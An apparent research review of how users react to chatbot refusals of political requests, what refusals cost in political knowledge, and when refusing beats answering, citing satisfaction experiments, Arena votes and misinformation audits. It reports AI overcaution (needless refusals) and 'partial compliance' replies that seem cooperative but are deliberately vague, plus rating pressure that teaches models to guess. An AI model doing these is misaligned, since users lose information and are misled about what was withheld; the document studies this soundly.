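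The system briefly explained its refusals, saying that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. These explanations raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when there were two refusals and by 0.18 points when there were four, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that explanations help only when refusals are infrequent. Repetition may be part of the reason, since people who got four explained refusals read each explanation twice. Even people who got two explained refusals were slightly less satisfied with their 18 replies overall than people who got none (3.21 compared with 3.38).

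Participants rated the system's answers about equally accurate whether or not it also refused questions, although admitting that it sometimes can't answer might be expected to make a system's other answers seem more reliable. They were right to rate them equally, because half the answers were false in every group. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would come to trust a system that refused mainly when it would otherwise have been wrong.

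Refusals didn't significantly change people's overall rating of the system, which included trust, usefulness and willingness to use it again. But people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that refused.

These results are only a loose guide to political refusals. The researchers left out questions about politics and other polarising subjects. The refusals in their study cited a lack of knowledge, while Copilot's "blocked content" message sounds more like a policy. Participants hadn't chosen the questions, whereas El Touny wanted to know what two particular documents said. If Copilot had complied, she would probably have received a usable summary rather than an invented one.

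### Does the wording matter?

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared how about 105 people reacted to four styles of denial. One study covered requests the model couldn't fulfil, and another covered requests its policies restricted. People found brief denials without a reason more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated replies that diverted them to something else.

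Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment in which 480 Americans rated eight replies each. Participants read a request along with a harmless or malicious motive. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The model answered fully, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, offered related information instead, or gave "partial compliance", meaning general information without the specifics.

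Participants preferred full answers whatever the motive, and responded worst to flat refusals. Partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again. Explanations and redirection fell in between.

Partial compliance is popular, but it may keep political information from users. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", a form of soft refusal. Someone who asked for a summary of the +972 article and got a vague paragraph about AI in warfare might be happier than El Touny was, but less likely to look for the original. The researchers asked participants how far the model had complied, but not what it had left out.

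The model's behaviour also predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers controlled for the motive behind the request. This is indirect evidence that a refusal could make readers suspect something improper about the request or the article. But people may simply rate helpful replies higher on everything, including ethics.

The participants acted out motives the researchers gave them, and may not have stayed in role. The 20 requests concerned offensive language, dangerous subjects, false information and privacy. Someone whose own political question is refused might react more strongly.

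### How refusals fare in public votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type their own requests, see replies from two models and vote for the better one. Nobody has to play a role. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical ones, which cite a lack of ability or information. The classifier labelled 88 percent of test replies correctly.

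| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after controlling for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their replies. Warnings lowered the chance far less. An assistant that summarised a violent article and added a note about its content would probably annoy people much less than one that refused.

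Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because they seem moralising or patronising. At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. If one model says it can't look up the current gold price and the other names a figure, the figure may be invented, so a sensible voter might choose the refusal. But if one model declines to tell a joke and the other tells a harmless one, the voter can see that the refusal was unnecessary.

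OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged only 30 percent of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. Voters rarely preferred a refusal, even when the request was flagged. Refusals won 11 percent of the time for flagged requests and 7 percent for the rest. Longer refusals won more often, perhaps because people value a reason or an alternative.

Most of the refusals of harmful requests that Li and colleagues studied cited ethics, so political refusals may be more like Pasch's ethical refusals than the refusals in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. But Pasch doesn't report results for politics separately. Arena voters also always see a second reply, whereas most people who use an assistant see only one and may not know that another model would have answered.

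### What do people do next?

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) comes closest to recording what users do after a refusal, using two large collections of real conversations. Because a model's output is partly random, the same model may refuse one user's request and answer a nearly identical request from another. Kireyev compared how often refused users and answered users sent another message. If their requests are equivalent, chance decides who gets the refusal, much as in an experiment.

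Thirteen combinations of model and collection had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4, from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was an increase of 8 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval was very wide (−6 to 22). Kireyev attributes the increase to users who retried the refused request.

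These figures suggest that refusals end some conversations early, but they don't show whether people go without the information. People who stop typing may have given up or opened a search engine, and those who send another message may be rewording the request, complaining or changing the subject. The study also covered only requests that OpenAI's classifier rated as at least slightly risky, which might include a request about a bombing but probably not a question about who won an election.

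There is less evidence on whether people abandon an assistant altogether. Kireyev cites earlier research in which a single failure to make progress preceded about 45 percent of long-term abandonments of a chatbot. Those failures weren't necessarily refusals, and may not have been why people left. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) model how refusals affect which models people choose and whether they make risky requests. Their data also come from votes on paired replies, so they don't show whether people leave one product for another.

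Researchers can learn little about reactions to refusals from complaints either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined samples from the same two collections of conversations that Kireyev used. Refusals made up about 2.5 percent of replies in one sample and less than 1 percent in the other, and users tended to comment on poor answers rather than on refusals. A company that relied on complaints in the chat could therefore miss many unwanted refusals.

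No published study seems to have followed people outside the chat after a refusal to see whether they search for the text, switch to another assistant or do without it. The gatekeeping argument depends on many of them doing without it. Researchers could check by recording which websites and assistants consenting volunteers open in the hour after a refusal.

### Do people see political refusals as biased?

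There seems to be no experiment on how people react when an assistant refuses a political request, or on whether they think the refusal is biased. Some might take a refusal as hostility to their side. Others might think a commercial product should stay out of politics, especially if it had refused their opponents too, though few users would know whether it had.

The closest research is about reactions to answers, not refusals. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had 7,434 participants give more than 208,000 ratings of AI replies to 200 political prompts taken from Reddit users. Participants on the liberal side approved of the models' default replies more than those on the conservative side did, except with Grok. People with different politics can therefore judge the same reply differently, and they may well do the same with refusals.

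*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a misconception with a model and found it less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. If refusing a request also makes an assistant seem biased, its later answers might be less persuasive too, even when they are accurate. To test this, researchers could have supporters of both sides in a war ask an assistant to summarize articles, have it refuse some requests at random, and then ask participants how biased it seemed and how far they believed its next answer.

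### Why satisfaction isn't learning

People can be satisfied with a reply that misinforms them. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people rated invented answers about 1.6 points higher than refusals, even though anyone who believed an invented answer gained a new false belief and a refusal left people knowing no less than before. People will probably also give a refusal a low rating even if it leads them to read the whole article. None of these rating studies tested what people knew afterwards.

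The difference between satisfaction and learning also matters for training, because developers train models to give replies that people prefer. Nahar and colleagues imagine asking a model for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One reply is the wrong answer, "State College", and the other is a statement that the model isn't confident enough to answer. A rater may suspect that State College is wrong and still prefer it because it is at least an answer. A model trained on many such ratings learns to guess when it should express uncertainty.

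The votes that Pasch analysed suggest that this pressure could be strong for ethical refusals too. Excluding ties, voters preferred the ethical refusal in only about one comparison in seven. A developer that trained a model on such votes alone would teach it to refuse very little, whether users asked for a summary of a war report or for something dangerous.

Besides users' votes, developers often use a reward model, which scores replies automatically during training. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and used GPT-4o as a judge. Several of these gave flat refusals their highest scores when the request came with a malicious motive, and often ranked partial compliance below the other kinds of refusal. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, likewise found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but there was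 no such difference for technical refusals. A company that replaces human raters with models could therefore end up with an assistant that refuses more than its users want.

User ratings also don't directly reward accuracy or completeness. A company that wants better ratings but doesn't want its assistant to discuss a war can replace open refusals with vague, friendly answers, which would lower its refusal rate and make its users happier. We can't tell how much user ratings contributed to the fall in political refusals between 2024 and 2025, because several companies also loosened their written rules in that period.

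## Has an effect on political knowledge or opinion been measured?

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some people to have their political requests refused by an assistant and then tested what they knew or thought, so the effect that critics worry about is unmeasured. But researchers have tested what people learn, and how their opinions change, when an assistant does answer. People whose requests are refused miss at least part of that. How much the public misses also depends on how many people ask assistants political questions.

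### How many people ask assistants about politics?

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, surveyed 2,499 adults just after the general election of July 2024. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, report that 32 percent of chatbot users, or 13 percent of eligible voters, had used one for political information. The institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes this information as "directly relevant to their electoral choice", but the survey question covered UK current affairs and political issues over the previous four weeks, so someone who had asked a chatbot about a strike would have counted. In the same survey, only 9 percent chose AI chatbots when asked which sources they had used to follow politics, compared with 54 percent for television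 and 29 percent for internet search.

American polls from 2026 differ just as much. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, from October, 21 percent of adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. A Pew survey of 5,273 adults that month found only 8 percent using chatbots for election information, according to the news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Wording probably explains much of the gap, since AP-NORC counted plans as well as use and didn't limit the question to chatbots. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15 percent of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. The highest figure came from the broadest question, in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026). In that survey, 56 percent of adults said they never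 use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44 percent do so at least occasionally.

How often people use chatbots matters because someone who asks one political question a year is unlikely to meet a refusal. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in August 2025, 2 percent of adults got news from chatbots often, 7 percent sometimes and 16 percent rarely. Pew's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that by February 2026, 13 percent said they used chatbots for news, though the two questions may not be comparable.

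Among the people in Pew's October survey who used chatbots for election information, 76 percent wanted to know candidates' positions and 71 percent were checking something they had heard elsewhere. Forty percent wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for, a request assistants have good reason to treat cautiously.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes one such voter, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, who reminded ChatGPT that it had once answered a political question of his with "I can't help you with that." This time it compared candidates on criteria he chose, and he spent hours going through his ballot with it. So a refusal doesn't always stop people from trying again. But a reporter looking for voters who research their ballots with chatbots won't find the ones who gave up after a refusal.

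Conversation logs don't rely on people remembering what they asked. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used models to classify users' messages in 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, drawn from three public collections. Politics came up in 3.9 percent of them. The share was 3.3 percent in WildChat, which gathered conversations from people who used a free ChatGPT service and agreed to release their chats. It was 18.7 percent among conversations that users had chosen to share by public link. These percentages are probably a little high, because human coders agreed with only 77 percent of the "political" labels in a test sample. None of the collections is representative of the public or of all chatbot users.

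Zu's definition of politics includes benefits, taxes and courts. Elections made up only 4.8 percent of WildChat's political conversations, or about one in 630 of all its conversations. Across the three collections, 64.7 percent of political messages asked for information or an explanation. Another 11.8 percent were reproduction requests like El Touny's, asking the model to summarise, translate or extract something from a document. Many of these documents were probably official forms and notices rather than articles about a war.

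### What does a refused person lose by searching instead?

The AI Security Institute's researchers also ran an experiment with 1,147 people in the UK. Participants rated how much they agreed with 16 statements, half of them true, on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four subjects, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. About half used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude or Mistral) and the rest used a search engine.

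We can learn something about refusals from this design because people who give up after one are in much the same position as the participants were on the two subjects they didn't research, while people who search are in the position of the search group.

Researching a subject widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones by 0.26 units on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, where the average gap was 0.67. Someone who gives up after a refusal would miss that improvement. But the improvement differed by only 0.02 units between chatbot and search engine users. Chatbot users took an average of 17.9 minutes to research both subjects, and search engine users took 19.8. On these figures, someone who switches to a search engine after a refusal would spend about a minute more per subject and learn about as much.

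The result is too imprecise to show that chatbots and search are equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible, and their 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. They point out that this interval contains the whole negligible range, but equivalence would require the interval to fit inside that range. The interval's upper end is half the average benefit of doing any research, so search may teach noticeably less than a chatbot does.

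The researchers also told people to search and paid them for taking part, so the trial shows how much searching helps people who do it, but not how many would search on their own after a refusal. All four topics have plenty of material online in English, so the result doesn't apply to people who need a translation.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative American experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, use Google or get no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but not substantially more than Google users. The no-help group is a fair stand-in for users who give up after a refusal, except that nobody in it had asked for anything and been refused.

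A smaller experiment from August 2026 tested understanding rather than belief in single facts. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) had 194 people list arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water, before and after researching it. Chatbot users averaged 2.77 new arguments and search users 2.58. Their reasoning scored 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4, respectively. Neither difference was significant, but the study was designed to detect only a moderate effect, about half a standard deviation, and could easily have missed a smaller one. Chatbot users also spent longer on the task (about eight minutes, compared with five and a half), the reverse of the British result, so we can't be sure that users lose time when a refusal sends them to a search engine.

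Yu and Karatoprak Ersen cite a study by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, which found that people developed shallower knowledge from chatbots than from web searches. If this is right, a user who turns to a search engine after a refusal may end up understanding the subject better.

In the other study, *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave California voters either a traditional digital voter guide or a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the state's November 2024 referendums. Voters with the chatbot were better at answering in-depth questions and less overconfident. Those who knew least to begin with also felt that getting informed took less effort. This is the closest of these experiments to a reproduction request, because the chatbot was explaining an existing text, and voters who had the guide itself did worse. Refusing to summarise a long report might therefore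 leave a reader less informed, even if they then open the report themselves.

Search has changed since most of these experiments. The British trial compared chatbots with search that had no AI in it, but ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 60 percent of Americans read AI-generated summaries of search results. Someone who turns to search after a chatbot refuses may therefore still get an AI answer. This makes search a quicker substitute if the search engine's model covers the subject, and a worse one if it refuses the same requests as the chatbot.

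People who get no answer can miss more than facts. According to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), voters in California and Texas who used a chatbot built for the 2024 election reported a stronger intention to vote. In an experiment with 5,432 registered voters, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) found that AI-written material reduced belief in false election rumours. But researchers designed both the chatbot and the material to help voters, so these results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary answer from a general-purpose assistant.

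### Could refusals change opinions?

A person can find an equally accurate substitute after a refusal and still form a different opinion, because two accurate accounts can stress different things. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read factually accurate summaries of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968 for better representation of ethnic minorities. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia and others read summaries by GPT-4o. They then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

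| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal view | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative view | 3.36 | −0.13 |

If GPT-4o had refused to write its ordinary summary and the readers had gone to Wikipedia, their opinions would have been about a tenth of a point less liberal. If the model had leaned the other way, the same refusal would have made their opinions slightly more liberal. So we can't tell which side a refusal helps without knowing what the assistant would have written and what people read in its place. The shift isn't necessarily a loss, since there is no evidence that the Wikipedia readers were worse informed, though the experiment didn't test knowledge.

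The effect would probably be smaller for the subjects on which people complain about refusals, such as Gaza, where most people who ask already have a view. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said that the team deliberately chose little-known events, and that familiar ones such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect. Karell added that small effects might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but nobody has tested this.

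Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) came closest to assigning refusals at random in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, though that wasn't their aim. They gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for the conservative version and none for the liberal one. Participants used their version to learn about obscure topics and to divide a city's spare funds among four services.

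People generally moved towards the bias of the version they used. Democrats who consulted the conservative version, for example, cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. These results don't show that refusals protect people from influence, because the neutral group can't be treated as people whose assistant refused. The questionnaire was a separate check on the models. In the task about obscure topics, 81 percent of participants opened by asking what the topic was, and only about 6 percent asked for the model's opinion. The neutral version didn't withhold information from the others, though it may have withheld opinions from those few.

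The neutral version shifted opinions too, moving both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on two topics that liberals tend to support, multifamily housing and an old wildlife law. An assistant that avoids taking sides can evidently still change minds through the information it gives. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation, as PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* notes, so the shifts may have faded.

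Omissions may affect opinion more than open refusals do. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment in which one-sided information in AI search answers strongly shifted people's attitudes toward ranked-choice voting, which many Americans know little about. An assistant that leaves out one side's case gives a similarly one-sided answer.

Experiments on deliberate persuasion give a rough idea of how much a single conversation can change someone's views. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes one in which a chatbot built to favour Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale in about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the largest study of this kind, covered almost 77,000 people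 in the UK and more than 700 issues. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, arguments packed with facts and evidence were the most persuasive but tended to be less accurate. If most of the persuasive effect comes from facts, an assistant that withholds them also loses most of its influence, not all of which would have been beneficial.

If a refusal makes an assistant seem biased, its later answers may also lose some influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a short message telling participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive. A refusal, however, is a much vaguer sign of bias than that message.

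### How large could the effect on the public be?

We can combine these pieces into a rough estimate by multiplying four quantities:

average effect on the public = share who ask × share of them refused × share of those who find no substitute × effect on each person who goes without

The effect is given in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from each other. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move a person of average knowledge from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, or to about the 42nd if a refusal lowered their knowledge by that much.

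| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who ask assistants about politics | 13% | 60% |
| Share of them refused | 3% | 36% |
| Share of those who find no substitute | 50% | 50% |
| Effect on each person who goes without | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average effect on all adults | 0.00039 | 0.0216 |
| People needed in each group to detect it | about 105 million | about 34,000 |

All of these inputs are assumptions, and some are close to guesses. The 13 percent comes from the British survey, and the 60 percent is ISD's figure for Americans who read AI summaries in search results, most of whom aren't asking about politics. The refusal rates are based on Pan and Xu's questions about Chinese politics in Chinese, where the highest rate among the American models was about 3 percent and DeepSeek's was about 36 percent. No study supports the 50 percent. The 0.2 lies between two of the opinion effects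 that Shu and colleagues found, and nobody has shown that missing one summary affects knowledge that much.

The last row of the table describes a hypothetical study in which researchers give a random half of the participants an assistant that refuses as usual and the other half one that never refuses, whether or not they ever ask about politics. With *n* people in each group, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error, or typical chance fluctuation, of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 percent level, the true effect, *d*, must be about 2.8 times the standard error. Solving *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) for *n* gives roughly 16/*d*².

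In the low case, each group would have to be larger than the population of the UK. On a factual question that half the public can answer, an effect of 0.00039 standard deviations would change the share who get it right by 0.02 percentage points. Pew's October survey had a margin of error of 1.5 points, about 75 times as large. Adding participants wouldn't solve the problem, because the error from a tiny difference in who agreed to answer could easily be larger than the effect.

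The high case would change the share by about one percentage point. Detecting that change would take about 69,000 people in all, fewer than took part in the *Levers* experiments. Political knowledge might therefore fall measurably in a country where most adults rely on a model that refuses a third of political questions, at least if people there had few other sources. The high case doesn't describe the UK or the United States.

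An effect can be too small to detect without being zero. In a country of 50 million adults, the low case means that 97,500 people go without something they asked for. Each of them loses as much as each affected person does in the high case, but the average loss is tiny because more than 49 million others lose nothing. If most of the 97,500 wanted to read about the same war, for example, a national survey could miss a large effect on them.

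The people with the fewest alternatives to an AI assistant may also be the ones who ask it most about politics. Zu found that politics came up in 3.9 percent of WildChat conversations from places with a closed internet and 2.9 percent from places with an open one. This is only a correlation, and people in closed countries who reach ChatGPT at all are unusual, but it suggests that a calculation for a whole population could miss those who depend most on an assistant.

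The formula could underestimate or overestimate the effect. It treats the refusal rate for single requests as the share of people who ever meet a refusal. Someone who makes 20 political requests, each with an independent 3 percent chance of refusal, has a 46 percent chance of at least one. Using 46 percent in the low case raises the average effect to about 0.006, which would take around 450,000 people per group to detect. The 46 percent figure is probably too high for most users, since models tend to refuse the same few subjects repeatedly rather than at random.

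Omissions would add to the total, and for them the share of people who find no substitute would be close to 100 percent. But the formula leaves out any gains, and some people who are refused will learn more from the original text. An effect of 0.2 on a quiz about the refused article would also mean a far smaller effect on general political knowledge.

Researchers can replace the two weakest inputs without studying the whole public. If they gave refusals to everyone in one group and answers to everyone in the other, they would need about 400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2, assuming nobody in the refused group found a good substitute. If half of the refused group found one, the average effect would halve to 0.1 and the study would need about 1,600 people per group, which is still an ordinary size for this field.

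A study of refusals could reuse much of an existing design. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested how models influence views about 65 policy proposals in an experiment with 4,088 Americans. A control group talked to a model about travel (Cosmos Institute, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*). Researchers could add a third group whose assistant refuses to discuss the proposal, let its members look elsewhere for half an hour, and then test what all three groups know about the proposal.

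## When is refusing better than answering?

The experiments on political learning compared people who got no answer with people who got a mostly accurate one. But assistants also give wrong answers, and some accurate answers help people do harm. Whether an assistant should refuse depends on how likely its answer is to be wrong, how much damage a wrong answer would do, and what the user will do if it refuses.

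If a right answer is worth *b* to the user, a wrong one does harm *h*, and the assistant is wrong with probability *e*, then answering is worth (1 − *e*)*b* − *eh* on average. If refused users learn nothing, refusing is worth zero, so refusing is better when *e* exceeds *b*/(*b* + *h*). For example, if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should refuse when it would be wrong more than 25 percent of the time. Good search engines strengthen the case for refusing because they reduce what users lose when the assistant refuses. If refused users recover half the benefit by searching, the limit in this example falls to 12.5 percent.

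### False claims in the news

The most cited evidence for refusing comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* tests the leading chatbots on ten false claims that are spreading online. For each claim, analysts ask a neutral question, ask a question that assumes the claim is true, and pose as someone who wants to spread it. They mark each reply as a debunk, a repetition of the claim, or a non-response such as "I cannot provide an answer to this question."

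Chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31 percent in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while the rate at which they repeated false claims rose from 18 to 35 percent, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff". Chatbots that used to decline now search the web, where they find propaganda and treat it as credible.

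Debunks rose too, from 51 to 65 percent. If the whole change came from prompts that chatbots used to decline, then of every 31 former non-responses, 17 became false claims and 14 became debunks. Anyone who thinks a false claim does at least as much harm as a debunk does good should then prefer the cautious chatbots of 2024, unless the users they refused found something worse elsewhere. But NewsGuard (2025) also reports a broader failure rate that counts non-responses as failures, and that rate fell from 49 to 35 percent.

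The trade-off is less clear in the months between. The table adds figures from NewsGuard's *October 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), the December 2024 edition (2025) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Month | False claim repeated | Non-response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
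| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between October and December 2024, the rate of false claims rose by almost 16 points while the non-response rate stayed the same. Between July and August 2025, the rate of false claims rose by 15 points while the non-response rate fell by only 5. Both increases are nearly as large as the 17-point rise over the whole year. Each edition uses only ten claims, so a few difficult ones can change the result considerably. NewsGuard suggested that chatbots did well in July because there was less breaking news.

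The results for individual chatbots also count against a simple trade-off between refusing to answer and repeating false claims. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. Perplexity hadn't refused any prompts in 2024, so a drop in refusals can't explain the change. In August 2025, Claude repeated 10 percent of the claims and Gemini 17 percent, although neither refused any prompts.

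Web access may have caused both trends. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that companies gave chatbots web access during the same period that they made chatbots answer more prompts. A model without web access has to decline many questions about last week's news because it lacks the information. Once it can search, it can answer those questions, but it can also draw on bad sources. Many of the non-responses that disappeared may therefore have been due to a lack of information rather than political caution.

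By January 2026 the false-claim rate had fallen to just over 28 percent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The summary doesn't include a non-response rate, so the chatbots may have become more accurate or may just have declined to answer more often.

NewsGuard's scoring also penalises some refusals that most people would want. If a chatbot declines to write a hoax article but doesn't debunk the hoax, NewsGuard counts the reply as a non-response. NewsGuard defends such prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by saying that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to include the prompts, but it doesn't make refusing them a failure. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, since it is launching its own AI news product and cites the 35 percent figure to advertise it.

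Refusing protects users only if they don't then turn to a worse source. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. A chatbot that refused these questions would have sent many people to a less reliable source. We can't compare the result directly with NewsGuard's audits because, unlike in those audits, nobody in this test posed as a propagandist.

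A better policy might be to decline whenever the assistant hasn't found good evidence, whatever the subject. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about that day's BBC stories. More than 70 percent of the errors occurred because the chatbot couldn't find a relevant article or answered from a different one. When it had the right source, it was almost always correct. An assistant that said "I can't find a report of this" in those cases would avoid many errors and could still answer questions on any subject.

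Models answer less accurately when the question contains a mistake. When researchers added a false detail to questions about American and Canadian news, the accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96 percent to 19–70 percent. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false details but still answered only 55 percent of the questions correctly. A model may therefore detect a mistake in a question and still answer wrongly, so detecting one is a good reason to refuse.

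### Voting rules and official sources

Voting rules differ by state and change often, and a voter who gets a deadline wrong may not be able to vote. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict which election questions Bard and its AI search would answer. It has since loosened its limits on the chatbot, now called Gemini. In *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) describes Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as becoming more open to questions about that year's midterms.

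Around February 2, 2026, Google began answering many election searches with a list of links instead of a written summary, at least for a time, while searches on other subjects still got summaries. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) documents the change, which happened in the middle of a study. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but no reply recommended the state's official election website, which 55.6 percent of the summaries had mentioned. The loss was smaller than this suggests, since the lists still contained between one and two links to state government pages on average. When the researchers asked Google's AI about the change, it gave reasons that included reducing errors and making search easier to make money from, though these may not have been Google's reasons.

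Tests from 2026 suggest that Google had reason to be careful. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a study of seven AI products by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 percent of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), adds that Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website.

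At these rates, the formula favours refusal by ChatGPT if a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Claude, the threshold is twice as much. An industry-wide ban on election questions would make both refuse despite this difference.

Other studies found very different error rates. States United found no factual errors in early 2026, though it asked basic questions about only three states. In June, ISD tested ten states, which it chose partly because their rules were changing, and found that 12 percent of answers in English were outdated or inaccurate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The questions differed too much for these figures to show a trend.

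Supplying assistants with better data hasn't solved the problem. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic had promoted partnerships for trusted election information, but ChatGPT still listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri.

Sending voters to an official source is better than either answering or refusing when the source has the answer, the voter can easily use it, and an error would be harmful and hard to notice. A question about the nearest polling place meets these conditions. The assistant usually doesn't know the user's address, and the state has a lookup tool. In the States United study, ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2 percent of its replies to that question, but in only 33.6 percent of its other replies.

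For a registration deadline, the assistant could give both the date and a link for checking it. Suppose 1,000 voters ask, 59 get a misleading answer, and half of those check the link. About 30 remain misled, while the 941 whose answers weren't misleading don't have to search. States United proposes including such a link in every election answer. It also praises Claude's banner, shown above or beside its answers, which links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. The banner can help even when the answer is wrong, but only if people click on it.

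An official source is less useful to people who don't read its language well. In ISD's test, 71 percent of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent in Spanish. Spanish speakers therefore have more reason to check the official page, but may find it harder to read. A government is also a poor authority on its own conduct. Voters can find poll closing times on a state website, but they need other sources too if they want to know whether the last election was fair, especially in a country where the government controls the count.

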